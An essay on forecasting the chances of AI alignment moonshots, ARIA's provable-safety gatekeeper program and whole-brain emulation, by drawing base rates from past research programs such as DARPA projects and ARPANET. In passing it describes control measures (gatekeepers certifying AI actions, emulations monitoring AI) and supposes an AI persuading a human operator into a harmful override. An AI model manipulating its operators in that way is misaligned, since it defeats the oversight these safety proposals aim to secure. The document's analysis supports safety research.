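# Using the track record of ambitious research programs to estimate the odds of alignment moonshots

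## What alignment moonshots promise and what a base rate can say about them

An alignment moonshot is a long-shot technical program that, if it worked, would remove much of the risk that advanced AI acts against human intentions. Two examples are provable safety, which aims at a mathematical guarantee about an AI system's effects, and whole-brain emulation, which aims at a working computer model of a particular brain. Nobody has completed either one, so neither has a success rate of its own. A forecaster can instead form a starting probability from the records of older research programs, such as the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and decades of work on fusion power.

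Both proposals respond to the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. A system that behaves well in testing may still behave badly once it is more capable or meets a situation that nobody tested. Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, gave a common argument for why a failure could be catastrophic. An intelligent system with goals rearranges the world to suit them, a more intelligent one can rearrange more of it, and most very large changes would kill people. Values already differ starkly between animal species, and the range of possible machine values is probably much wider, so only a small part of that range would lead a powerful system to leave human life in place.

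Much alignment research improves existing systems a little at a time. A moonshot produces most of its benefit at the end, if at all, so anyone considering funding or joining one needs some idea of the odds. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, funds a provable-safety program. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann lists ARIA's criteria for any program: it should change what people think possible or valuable, have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. A program can meet all three criteria with either a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance of working, and the expected benefit per pound is thirty times higher in the second case.

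A rough calculation in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the $100 million would lower the chance of a permanent catastrophe by about three in a million. Any such estimate changes in proportion to the probabilities that go into it. People deciding whether to work on emulation face the same calculation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, few enough that one person joining or leaving can alter the field's course.

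### Provable safety

A provable-safety system would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model would be a set of equations for how generators, lines and demand respond to the controller's commands, including the uncertainties. The specification might be an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against what would have happened had the controller done nothing, a form that Ammann gives as an example. For the certificate, engineers could use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. If that number always falls as the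 system runs, the grid must settle back towards a stable state after a disturbance. Writing such a function by hand for a grid under a neural network's control may be hopeless. But checking a candidate function is far easier than finding one, so engineers can have an AI search for one and a small trusted program check it, without having to trust the AI that did the search.

Such a proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the model omits the engineer who can override the controller, the proof can't rule out an AI talking that engineer into something foolish. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read and judge. Engineers have verified some real software, including an operating-system kernel, but the proposal is a long shot because it would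 have to extend that work to a powerful AI's effects on the world.

ARIA originally promised a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The program started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, but ARIA has already moved £18 million from machine-learning work into mathematical tools, and the applications now begin with cybersecurity. Ammann says the program changed because frontier AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected and timely international consensus on gatekeepers became less likely. Anyone estimating the program's chance of success has to say which version they mean, because cheap verified software by 2027 would be a real achievement but would not fulfil the original promise.

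### Whole-brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A simulation, in their usage, only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

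To build an emulation, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the subject dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image the slices, and trace the neurons and their connections to make a map called a connectome. They then fit a computer model to the data and test it against recordings they held back and in a simulated or robotic body. Such models are still a long way from emulating a person. So far they reproduce specific behaviours of a worm and known circuit dynamics in a fly.

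The case for emulation as a safety route is that emulations would be relatively familiar. Salamon says in a talk that a copy of a person would have that person's values, and that society could prepare for it using what it already knows about people. In a related abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that emulations running fast and in many copies could monitor later, less human AI systems. Emulations would also have more thinking time per unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over brute force in the design of those systems.

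The talk uses the atomic bomb to estimate the benefit of speed. By her account, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building it. If a leader with a similar margin ran its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, those four years would allow four thousand years of work on safety. The estimate depends heavily on that multiplier, since at five times human speed the same lead would allow twenty years of work.

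A later version came from David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad. He led ARIA's program before its current phase, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. He thought his plan might produce human uploads, meaning emulations of particular people, before 2040 if funding were unlimited. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion between Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organizer, gives two reasons for pursuing uploads: uploaded alignment researchers would run faster, and an upload might come with better assurance of human values than a language model does.

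Researchers disagree about how much assurance emulation would provide. The abstract reports that the vast majority of participants in a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make for a safer entrance to AGI, but this was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend. *3. Uploading* objects that humans are not automatically aligned with human values; a person can understand what others want and still act against them. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, pointed out that emulations could multiply extremely quickly, so it would matter greatly whether the first ones were mentally stable, loyal and humane.

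An unfinished program might also do damage. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be bad, because the partial results would speed up ordinary AI before any emulation existed to help. Salamon had seen the same difficulty, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience also contribute to brain-like AI. She was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

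These objections mostly leave the engineering alone. They concern what happens if the engineering works, or half works, and a forecaster can keep the two matters apart by writing

P(moonshot reduces risk) = P(it works) × P(it reduces risk, given that it works).

A program with a 10 percent chance of working, and a 50 percent chance of helping if it works, has a 5 percent chance of both working and helping. Past research programs are mainly evidence about the chance of working. A forecaster has to rely much more on argument to estimate the chance that a working program helps and the harm that a failed attempt might cause.

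### Base rates and the inside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum about judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. The members, including a curriculum expert named Seymour, estimated how long the job would take. *The outside view* reports that Seymour's estimate was close to everyone else's. Moments later, Kahneman asked him about other teams that had tried something similar. Seymour said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team below average, "but not by much". The team delivered the textbook after eight years, and nobody ever used it.

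Seymour's other teams are a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster compares with a new one. The share of them that succeeded, 60 percent, is the base rate. If Kahneman had taken 60 percent as his probability of finishing before considering anything specific to his own team, it would have been his prior. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the standard account of the two ways to forecast. A planner can take the inside view, which means focusing on the specific project and estimating what will happen in it, or the outside view, which means looking at how projects of the same class usually turn out.

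The 40 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Seymour's informal survey drew entirely on his own memory, and Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that it was not up to scientific standards. Another published version of the story, which *Kahneman's planning anecdote* quotes, gives an even chance of failure instead. Even so, the eight years the project took fell within Seymour's range. The people in the room had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting, yet they quietly dropped his forecast and continued the project.

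### What a prior can and cannot settle

A prior gives later evidence something to act on. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the program will succeed than if it will fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reference class gives 5 percent, which is odds of 1 to 19. An early result four times as probable in a program that will succeed raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. An enthusiast who wants to claim 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1, needs evidence with a ratio of 76. The claim may still be right, but the enthusiast now has to produce evidence of that strength, and overconfidence becomes much easier to spot.

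Dalrymple's forecasts for uploading illustrate the inside view. He gave about a 70 percent chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker, because a scan would have to distinguish many kinds of these molecules, which govern how a neuron responds to signals. He gave about a 30 percent chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one. If either obstacle were fatal and the two were independent, the plan would have a 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent, chance of avoiding both. That is not his forecast, since he also described possible ways around the protein problem. But even a careful list of obstacles includes only those that somebody has thought of. Another worry in the discussion was that researchers might find a mismatch between a simulation and living tissue and be unable to work out what they had missed. For an outside view, Thiergart pointed to attempts to emulate a tiny worm, which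 had run for more than ten years, longer than experts predicted, though with little money and few people.

The outside view works best on repeated tasks. *Planning Fallacy* describes research by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar tasks in the past, the students answered "one day before deadline". An essay closely resembles the ones before it, but no earlier program resembles a gatekeeper AI or a human upload nearly as closely, so the base rate deserves less weight. Only experiments, not a count of past programs, can show whether fluorescent tags will distinguish enough proteins in human brain tissue.

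### The order of work

A forecaster who wants a prior for a moonshot has six jobs, and the curriculum team can stand in for the moonshot in each.

1. Define success before looking at outcomes. Kahneman's team succeeded if the test is a finished textbook. It failed if the test is a textbook that schools used.
2. Choose the reference classes. Seymour used curriculum teams, but teams writing any textbook, or any long committee project, would also have been defensible and might have given other numbers.
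3. Count the outcomes, and go looking for failures that people have forgotten. A team that broke up in its first year is easy to forget, so the true failure rate may well have been above 40 percent.
4. Read the closest cases in detail, to learn why the teams that gave up did so and whether the same causes are present now.
5. Adjust for the differences. "Below average, but not by much" justifies a small step down from the base rate and no more.
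6. Compute a range. The two versions of the story give a 50 to 60 percent chance of finishing, and a cut of five points for a slightly weak team makes that 45 to 55 percent. The chance of finishing in under seven years, on Seymour's recollection, is close to zero.

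## Deciding what counts as success and who gets credit

A finished textbook that no school uses passes one test of success and fails another. Research programs face at least four such tests:

1. The program met its technical specification.
2. It finished on time and within budget.
3. Someone used the result.
4. The result served the purpose behind the program.

A program can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest. Engineers may deliver what the contract required to a customer who has already bought something else. They may also miss the specification and still produce something good enough to use. The second test matters more for an alignment moonshot than for most research, because a safety technology that arrives after the dangerous systems do may be worth very little.

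Suppose a government agency spends five years and £50 million on a robot that crawls through gas mains looking for cracks. The contract requires the robot to find 95 percent of cracks longer than 1 millimetre, and the agency wants to reduce gas explosions. In the fourth year the agency relaxes the requirement to 3 millimetres. The robot meets the new requirement on schedule and within budget. One gas company tries it for eighteen months and then stops, and the number of explosions doesn't change. Two people could score this history as follows.

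| Test | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Fail: it misses the original 1 mm requirement | Pass: it meets the revised 3 mm requirement |
| Time and budget | Pass | Pass |
| Use | Fail: a trial is not adoption | Pass: a gas company ran it for eighteen months |
| Purpose | Fail | Fail |
| Total | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The scorers agree on every fact about the robot but disagree about which specification counts and how much use is enough. If a forecaster counted any program with at least two passes as a success, a reference class of twenty programs like this one would have a base rate of zero using the strict scorer's judgments and 100 percent using the lenient scorer's.

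The tests also inform different parts of a forecast. Past programs' results on the first two are evidence of whether a moonshot will work, and work in time. The tests of use and purpose mostly concern whether a working moonshot would reduce risk.

### The missing DARPA rate

Auditors ran into this problem at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. DARPA says a technology has made a "transition" when it passes from research to a user, usually a military one, which is roughly the third test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often this happened. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) reports that the auditors could not give a reliable figure for the 150 programs DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, because the agency had defined and assessed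 its outcomes too inconsistently.

One of the disputed programs looked for ways to prevent biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA counted the project as a transition because it had gone on to further development. GAO counted it as a failure to transition because the funding had ended. The Defense Department had no standard definition of a transition and left its agencies to choose their own.

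Reclassifying one project out of 150 changes the rate by less than a percentage point, but reclassifying a whole category of such projects would change it substantially. Suppose 50 of the programs had clearly reached users, 50 clearly had not, and 50 had gone on to further development and then stopped. The transition rate would be either 33 or 67 percent, depending on whether the last group counted as successes. (These numbers are invented; nobody has published the real split.) Even a reliable rate would cover only programs that DARPA had successfully completed, so it would be too high for a forecaster estimating the odds at the start of a program, when it could still be cancelled.

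GAO examined ten randomly chosen programs to learn what helps a technology reach users, but ten is too few to estimate the share of programs that make the transition. If five of the ten had done so, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. GAO also recommended that DARPA review its transition plans regularly, train its managers better and share more technical data. The Defense Department declined, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. A cohort study, which follows every program begun in a given period, can give a better estimate only if its researchers use one definition of success throughout.

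DARPA reasonably defended itself by saying that it exists mainly to show what is possible. Defense One's *GAO*, a news article about the audit, describes the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition to develop robots for disasters too dangerous for people. The agency said its main aim was to advance robotics in general. If no fire service or army unit ever used one of the robots, the challenge would fail the third test but might still pass the fourth. But "advancing robotics" is so broad that almost any competent program would pass.

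### Would it have happened anyway?

A program can pass all four tests and still have added little, if the result was coming anyway. Its counterfactual credit is the difference it made:

credit = P(result by a given date, with the program) − P(result by that date, without it).

If a result had a 90 percent chance of happening with the program and an 80 percent chance without it, the program deserves ten percentage points of credit, however impressive the result looks. Nobody can observe the second probability, because the world without the program never happened. Credit also depends on the date being considered. A program that brings a technology forward by five years may deserve most of the credit for the technology existing in 1975 and almost none for it existing in 2000.

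The argument over who invented the internet shows how far estimates can differ. In 1966 DARPA, then called ARPA, began ARPANET, a network that used packet switching, which breaks data into small parts for sending and then puts them back together. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018) credits DARPA-funded research with contributions that led to the internet. In 2012 the columnist Gordon Crovitz called the government's role an "urban legend" in the Wall Street Journal and gave more of the credit to Xerox PARC, a corporate laboratory. Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* rebutted his column the same day.

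Robert Taylor, who started ARPANET, claimed less for it than many of its admirers do. In a message quoted in nethistory.info's *Internet history*, he wrote that ARPANET "was not an internet", because an internet connects two or more networks. The Computer History Museum's *Who invented which Internet?* suggests that the first experimental connection of that kind may have been the European Informatics Network, which linked the French network Cyclades with a British one in 1973. Xerox PARC began experimenting with its own method at nearly the same time. DARPA's Bob Kahn and Stanford's Vint Cerf then designed TCP/IP, the protocol that eventually won, using some ideas from Cyclades.

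Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2013), in *The History of the Internet*, go further, describing ARPANET as one network among many and not an especially large one. In their account, TCP/IP became universal through network effects, as each new user made it more useful to the next, and historical accidents helped it spread. If they are right, a different standard could have won, and the world would probably still have ended up with some kind of internet.

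The best evidence for a large DARPA contribution comes from the start of ARPANET. According to Good Science Project, many in the field did not bid on the ARPANET contract because they thought the specification infeasible. The research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman took the contract and built the network. If most of the capable firms thought the job could not be done, few of them were likely to do it unprompted. This is good evidence of DARPA's contribution to ARPANET in 1969, but much weaker evidence of its contribution to a worldwide internet thirty years later.

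DARPA probably deserves most of the credit for ARPANET, a good share for the protocol that won, and a smaller share for the internet existing at all. That order is fairly secure, but nobody has a sound way to assign percentages. The American Historical Association (2019) similarly says that readers who think the internet came from ARPANET are right "to an extent".

Whether ARPANET counted as a success would also have depended on when someone judged it. Peter (2012) argued in *infrastructure history*, on a mailing list, that people would now remember ARPANET as a failed military project if governments, businesses and other organizations in many countries had not later adopted it. The engineers' work would have been the same either way. People who tell the story may also have an interest in the verdict, because different histories of computing support different technology policies, as *Competing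 Histories of Technology* points out.

Someone who only wants to know whether provable safety will exist by 2035 can count successes without asking who deserves credit, but a funder has to ask, because money spent on something that was coming anyway is wasted. ARIA's criteria require that a program's result be unlikely without it, and the agency made this kind of judgment in 2025. Its Safeguarded AI program had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop machine-learning capabilities. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that such a team now seemed much less valuable because he expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default". ARIA cancelled the competition for the funding before choosing a team.

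### When the target moves

That cancellation was part of a larger change of goal. Such changes also make successes harder to count, because a program can fail at what it first promised, adopt a new target and succeed at that.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) said that the gatekeeper ARIA first promised would have to "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of an autonomous agent. ARIA told applicants that the program would deploy an autonomous AI system under such a gatekeeper in a critical physical setting. It also wrote that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

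By November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points" within the program's lifetime, meaning applications that demonstrate AI-assisted verification on consequential systems, and a toolkit that makes them possible. As AI improves, Ammann expects to keep revising what counts as ambitious.

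If the program delivered a verified firewall in 2027, it would arguably pass the first test against the 2026 target but certainly fail it against the 2024 one. ARIA had good reasons for changing the target, and it didn't simply lower its standard, since it also widened the toolkit's intended scope even though the gatekeeper was no longer central. But a forecaster in 2040 who read only the later thesis would record a success without learning what ARIA had originally set out to do. The safest course is to record the outcome against both targets.

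Ordinary government procurement programs also revise their targets often. GAO reviewed 25 major acquisition programs at the US Department of Homeland Security during 2015. Since 2008, 12 had changed their key performance parameters, the requirements a system must meet to fulfil its purpose, after the department's leaders had approved them. The most common reasons were poorly defined original requirements and a desire for greater capabilities. Eleven programs were on track for both cost and schedule, eight were late or over cost, and six had no approved goals. The on-track share is therefore 44 percent of all the programs but 58 percent of those with approved goals. A research moonshot's targets are probably less stable than those of a procurement program, because its managers know less at the start about what they can build.

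Sometimes a field redefines a term, as geneticists did with a "complete" human genome. A forecaster then has to find out which definition people were using when the program began.

### Writing the claim before reading the history

Before looking at the history, the forecaster should write a resolvable claim that names a deliverable, a test, a judge and a date. The claim should be clear enough that an enthusiast and a sceptic would agree on whether it had come true. Someone who already knows how the famous programs turned out can easily choose a standard that their favourites meet. If the program later changes its target, the forecaster writes a second claim and keeps the first one unchanged.

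An early attempt, *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*, appeared on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. It had a deliverable and a date, and at one point traders put the chance at 66 percent, with very little money staked. It described gatekeepers as computations that simulate an action and let it through only if it is safe up to a given threshold. That definition is much easier to meet than ARIA's, which describes an AI that fully understands an agent's effects. A simple simulator that checks an industrial robot's movements might meet the market's definition, so traders could have agreed about the state of the technology and still disagreed about the answer.

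For provable safety, a forecaster might write these two claims:

- Modest version: By 31 December 2028, a company that runs power, water or air traffic systems has used a verified firewall for six months. The firewall comes with a machine-checked proof that it passes only the traffic its published rules allow, and AI wrote at least nine-tenths of that proof. An outside laboratory rechecks the proof, and hired attackers spend 90 days failing to get forbidden traffic through. Three verification researchers with no funding from the program decide whether the claim is true.
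- Full version: By 31 December 2035, an AI agent as capable as any on public sale has run part of a national electricity grid for a year, under a gatekeeper that blocks every action without a valid safety certificate. The certificate puts an upper limit on the probability of specified harms, and its world model includes the people who operate the grid. Independent teams search for six months for a harmful action that the gatekeeper would allow, and find none. The country's energy regulator decides.

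The modest version requires AI to write most of the proof because people have already done something similar by hand. As Ammann notes, verified components in HACMS, an earlier DARPA program, withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The full version covers the first three tests but not the fourth. No judge can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the claim could come true even if most AI systems ran without gatekeepers, so the forecaster has to estimate the reduction in risk separately.

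The corresponding claims for brain emulation might be:

- Modest version: By 31 December 2032, a research group has built a model of one particular nematode worm from that worm's own connectome and recordings. The organizers of the test have held back some recordings of the worm's neurons, including some that experimenters made while switching off individual neurons. The model predicts these as accurately as one recording predicts a repeat of the same experiment. The organizers, who took no part in building the model, decide.
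- Full version: By 31 December 2040, a laboratory is running an emulation of a particular person at human speed or faster. Before death the person answered several hundred questions about private memories, twice, a month apart, and a notary sealed the answers. The emulation agrees with them about as often as the person's two sets of answers agree with each other. It also completes a month-long research project to the standard of the person's earlier work. A panel of neuroscientists and researchers from the person's own field, none of whom works for the laboratory, decides.

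The experiments with switched-off neurons help to distinguish an emulation from a simulation that only matches the worm's ordinary behaviour. The sealed memories do the same for a person. The claim includes the research project because much of the safety case depends on emulated researchers doing useful work. The 2040 date follows Dalrymple's suggestion that, with unlimited funding, his plan might produce uploads before then. Anyone who expects ordinary funding should therefore give the full claim a lower probability than his plan implies.

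## Choosing reference classes and finding the forgotten failures

After writing a claim, the forecaster needs to find past cases to compare it with. Any program belongs to many classes, and those classes usually have different success rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Even if both figures are correct, a doctor with an English tuberculosis patient still doesn't know whether to recommend moving there.

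The doctor could look at English people with tuberculosis, but there may be no statistics on them. If the doctor also matches the patient's age, job and medical history, the class soon shrinks to the patient alone, whose outcome is still unknown. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That rule fails in Venn's case because English people and tuberculosis patients overlap, but neither group lies inside the other. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a class arises under every major interpretation of probability, including the view that a probability is just somebody's degree of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid it by calling the prior a personal opinion.

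Provable safety belongs to at least six reference classes. The last column below is a guess at how each class would move the prior, made before anyone has counted its successes and failures.

| Reference class | Why provable safety belongs in it | Likely effect on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to verify particular software by proof | It uses the same tools and many of the same people | Raises it, because engineers pick software they can specify |
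| National programs with one technical goal, such as Apollo | A government pays for a defined result | Raises it, at least while the list holds only famous programs |
| Programs at high-risk research agencies | The British government modelled ARIA on DARPA | Unclear, because the rate depends on what counts as a transition |
| Attempts to prove that a whole field is sound, such as David Hilbert's program in mathematics | It seeks a guarantee that covers everything a system might do | Lowers it, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Hilbert's original goal was out of reach |
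| AI projects that promised a general result by a certain date | It makes the same sort of promise | Lowers it, because many early promises came to little |
| Safety methods for nuclear power and aviation | ARIA took its standard for guarantees from these industries | Raises the chance of eventual success but lowers the chance of success in time, because engineers learned from decades of accidents |

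The best class also depends on the claim. A verified firewall is an ambitious but ordinary member of the first class. A gatekeeper that limits the harm from a powerful AI on a national grid has much less in common with that class, so using the same rate for both would be a mistake.

### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky laid the groundwork in 1979 for a method of forecasting from classes. Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo later set it out in five steps for executives, which *The outside view* quotes, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, adapted it for transport planners. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reduces it to three steps:

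1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

The first practical use of reference class forecasting came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In the reference class of 46 comparable rail projects, half had gone over budget by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. Adding those percentages to the base cost gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80 percent chance. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* reports that Arup thought even these figures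 were probably low, because the percentages were meant for plans at a later stage.

The longer version of the method also corrects the planner's own judgment. In an example from Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo's *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, while similar railways have cost $7 billion on average. If the correlation between such predictions and actual costs is 0.6, the corrected estimate is

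$7 billion + 0.6 × ($4 billion − $7 billion) = $5.2 billion.

With a correlation of zero, the planner would simply use the average.

A moonshot team could treat a probability in roughly the same way. Suppose the class has a success rate of 20 percent and the team puts its own chance at 70 percent. With a correlation of 0.6 the corrected figure is 50 percent, and with a correlation of 0.1 it is 25 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation for people who forecast moonshots, because few of their forecasts have come due. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore agree on the class and the formula and still reach very different estimates.

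Railways suit the method because they are numerous and similar. For the Edinburgh forecast, the researchers screened out projects with different regulatory and contractual arrangements, then tested statistically whether the rest were comparable. Flyvbjerg says the method helps most with projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology. He concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, and that forecasts based on past projects may miss outcomes more extreme than any of those projects had.

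Another difficulty is that the transport classes contain only completed projects. That does little harm when estimating the cost of a tram line, but the main uncertainty about a moonshot is whether anyone will complete it. A class of completed moonshots would have a completion rate near 100 percent, however many attempts had failed.

Planners tend to exaggerate how special their projects are. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, described a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) blames professional organizations for teaching project managers that projects are unique by definition. In practice, a "unique" project is usually one that nobody has tried locally, such as a city's first tram. The same paper accepts that if a project really were unique,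 an outside view would be impossible. Nobody anywhere has built a gatekeeper for a powerful AI, but even a gatekeeper program has to hire people, agree on a specification and keep its funding, and earlier programs are good evidence of how often those things go wrong.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

In October 2005, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing on a mailing list about whether any of this works for AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. He wrote that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that people who offer analogies instead tend to pick them after deciding on the answer.

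Hanson suggested collecting predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must have had a good idea of the result when he chose this class. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. For Yudkowsky, an outside view meant looking up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried pretty much the same thing. In his reply, Hanson (2005) admitted that dropping cases because of their effect on the result could bias it. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually improve on it, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

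Each of them is right about part of the problem. A crude rate can correct a wildly optimistic plan. Almost any sensible class would have shown Kahneman's colleagues that their two-year estimate was too short. A crude rate helps much less in deciding between 5 and 20 percent, where the choice of class may affect the answer more than the data does. Yudkowsky later complained, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, that people were using the phrase to cut off further argument.

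In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase and name the method they are using instead. He argued that its meaning had spread from reference class forecasting to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feelings about a prior and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. Experiments had supported reference class forecasting, and he thought the other methods were getting credit for that evidence because they shared its name. He had no objection to reference classes, and gave Tom Davidson's work on when transformative AI will arrive as an example of someone who really had used them.

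Some readers thought he had gone too far. One defended the term as a useful name for statistical reasoning that doesn't depend on a causal model of its subject, and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there are always several. This reader gave the example of an argument for early human-level AI. It held that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI should arrive when computers matched the human brain. But others had announced insect-level intelligence before. Nick Bostrom had dated it to the 1970s, and Hans Moravec, writing decades ago, had thought it recent. That loose class of earlier claims was a good reason to doubt the new one.

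Another critic expected the new vocabulary to change little, because people would go on choosing convenient classes and call the result reference class forecasting. The critic's test was whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. If it does, the forecaster is drawing an analogy. Comparing a verified gatekeeper with verified operating systems and compilers is an analogy under this test, because those all have fixed specifications and none of them has to model the outside world. The firewall comes much closer to passing. Analogies are still worth studying, but three successes among four analogous cases don't establish a 75 percent base rate.

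Kokotajlo's advice is sound even for someone who keeps using the phrase "outside view." The claim "Of 40 programs that met these rules, two succeeded" is much easier to check than "The outside view on provable safety is 5 percent," because a critic can point to a qualifying program that the count missed.

### Correcting for forgotten failures

Survivorship bias is the error of counting from a list that is more likely to include successes than failures. Seymour nearly made this error about the other curriculum teams. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that until somebody asked, Seymour had never realized that some of them failed to finish. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo say that the similar projects people recall most easily are typically successes.

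Forgetting failures can greatly inflate a base rate. Suppose governments began 160 ambitious programs, of which 70 succeeded and 90 failed. Suppose also that people remember 90 percent of the successes (63) and 30 percent of the failures (27). A forecaster working from memory would count 63 successes among 90 programs, a success rate of 70 percent. The true rate is 70 out of 160, or about 44 percent.

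In general, let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that people remember and *b* the share of failures. The observed rate *o* is

*o* = *as* / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*)).

Dividing remembered successes by remembered failures gives a simpler relation between the odds:

*o* / (1 − *o*) = (*a* / *b*) × *s* / (1 − *s*).

So the forecaster can divide the observed odds by *a*/*b* to get the true odds. An observed rate of 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Dividing by 0.9/0.3, or 3, gives odds of 0.78, which is a probability of 44 percent. Only the ratio matters, so the answer would be the same if people remembered 60 percent of successes and 20 percent of failures.

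The next table keeps the memory of successes at 90 percent and varies the rest.

| Failures remembered | True rate if 90% observed | True rate if 70% observed | True rate if 50% observed | True rate if 20% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| 45% | 82% | 54% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 75% | 44% | 25% | 8% |
| 18% | 64% | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 21% | 10% | 3% |

Some lists overrepresent failures instead, because auditors and newspapers write more about expensive disasters than about programs that quietly worked. If failures were twice as likely as successes to appear on such a list, an observed success rate of 70 percent would mean a true rate of about 82 percent.

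All these memory rates are invented, but a forecaster can estimate real ones by comparing two lists of programs from different kinds of source. Suppose one list comes from histories of technology and the other from old government budgets. The budget list has 30 successes and 40 failures. If 27 of the successes and 12 of the failures also appear in the histories, then the histories cover about 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate is accurate only if being on one list doesn't make a program more likely to be on the other. A notorious failure will probably be on both, so the comparison tends to overstate the share of failures that the histories cover.

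### Building a fairer list

The best remedy is to use a cohort study instead of relying on memory. It counts every program, so *a* and *b* are both 100 percent and nothing needs correcting.

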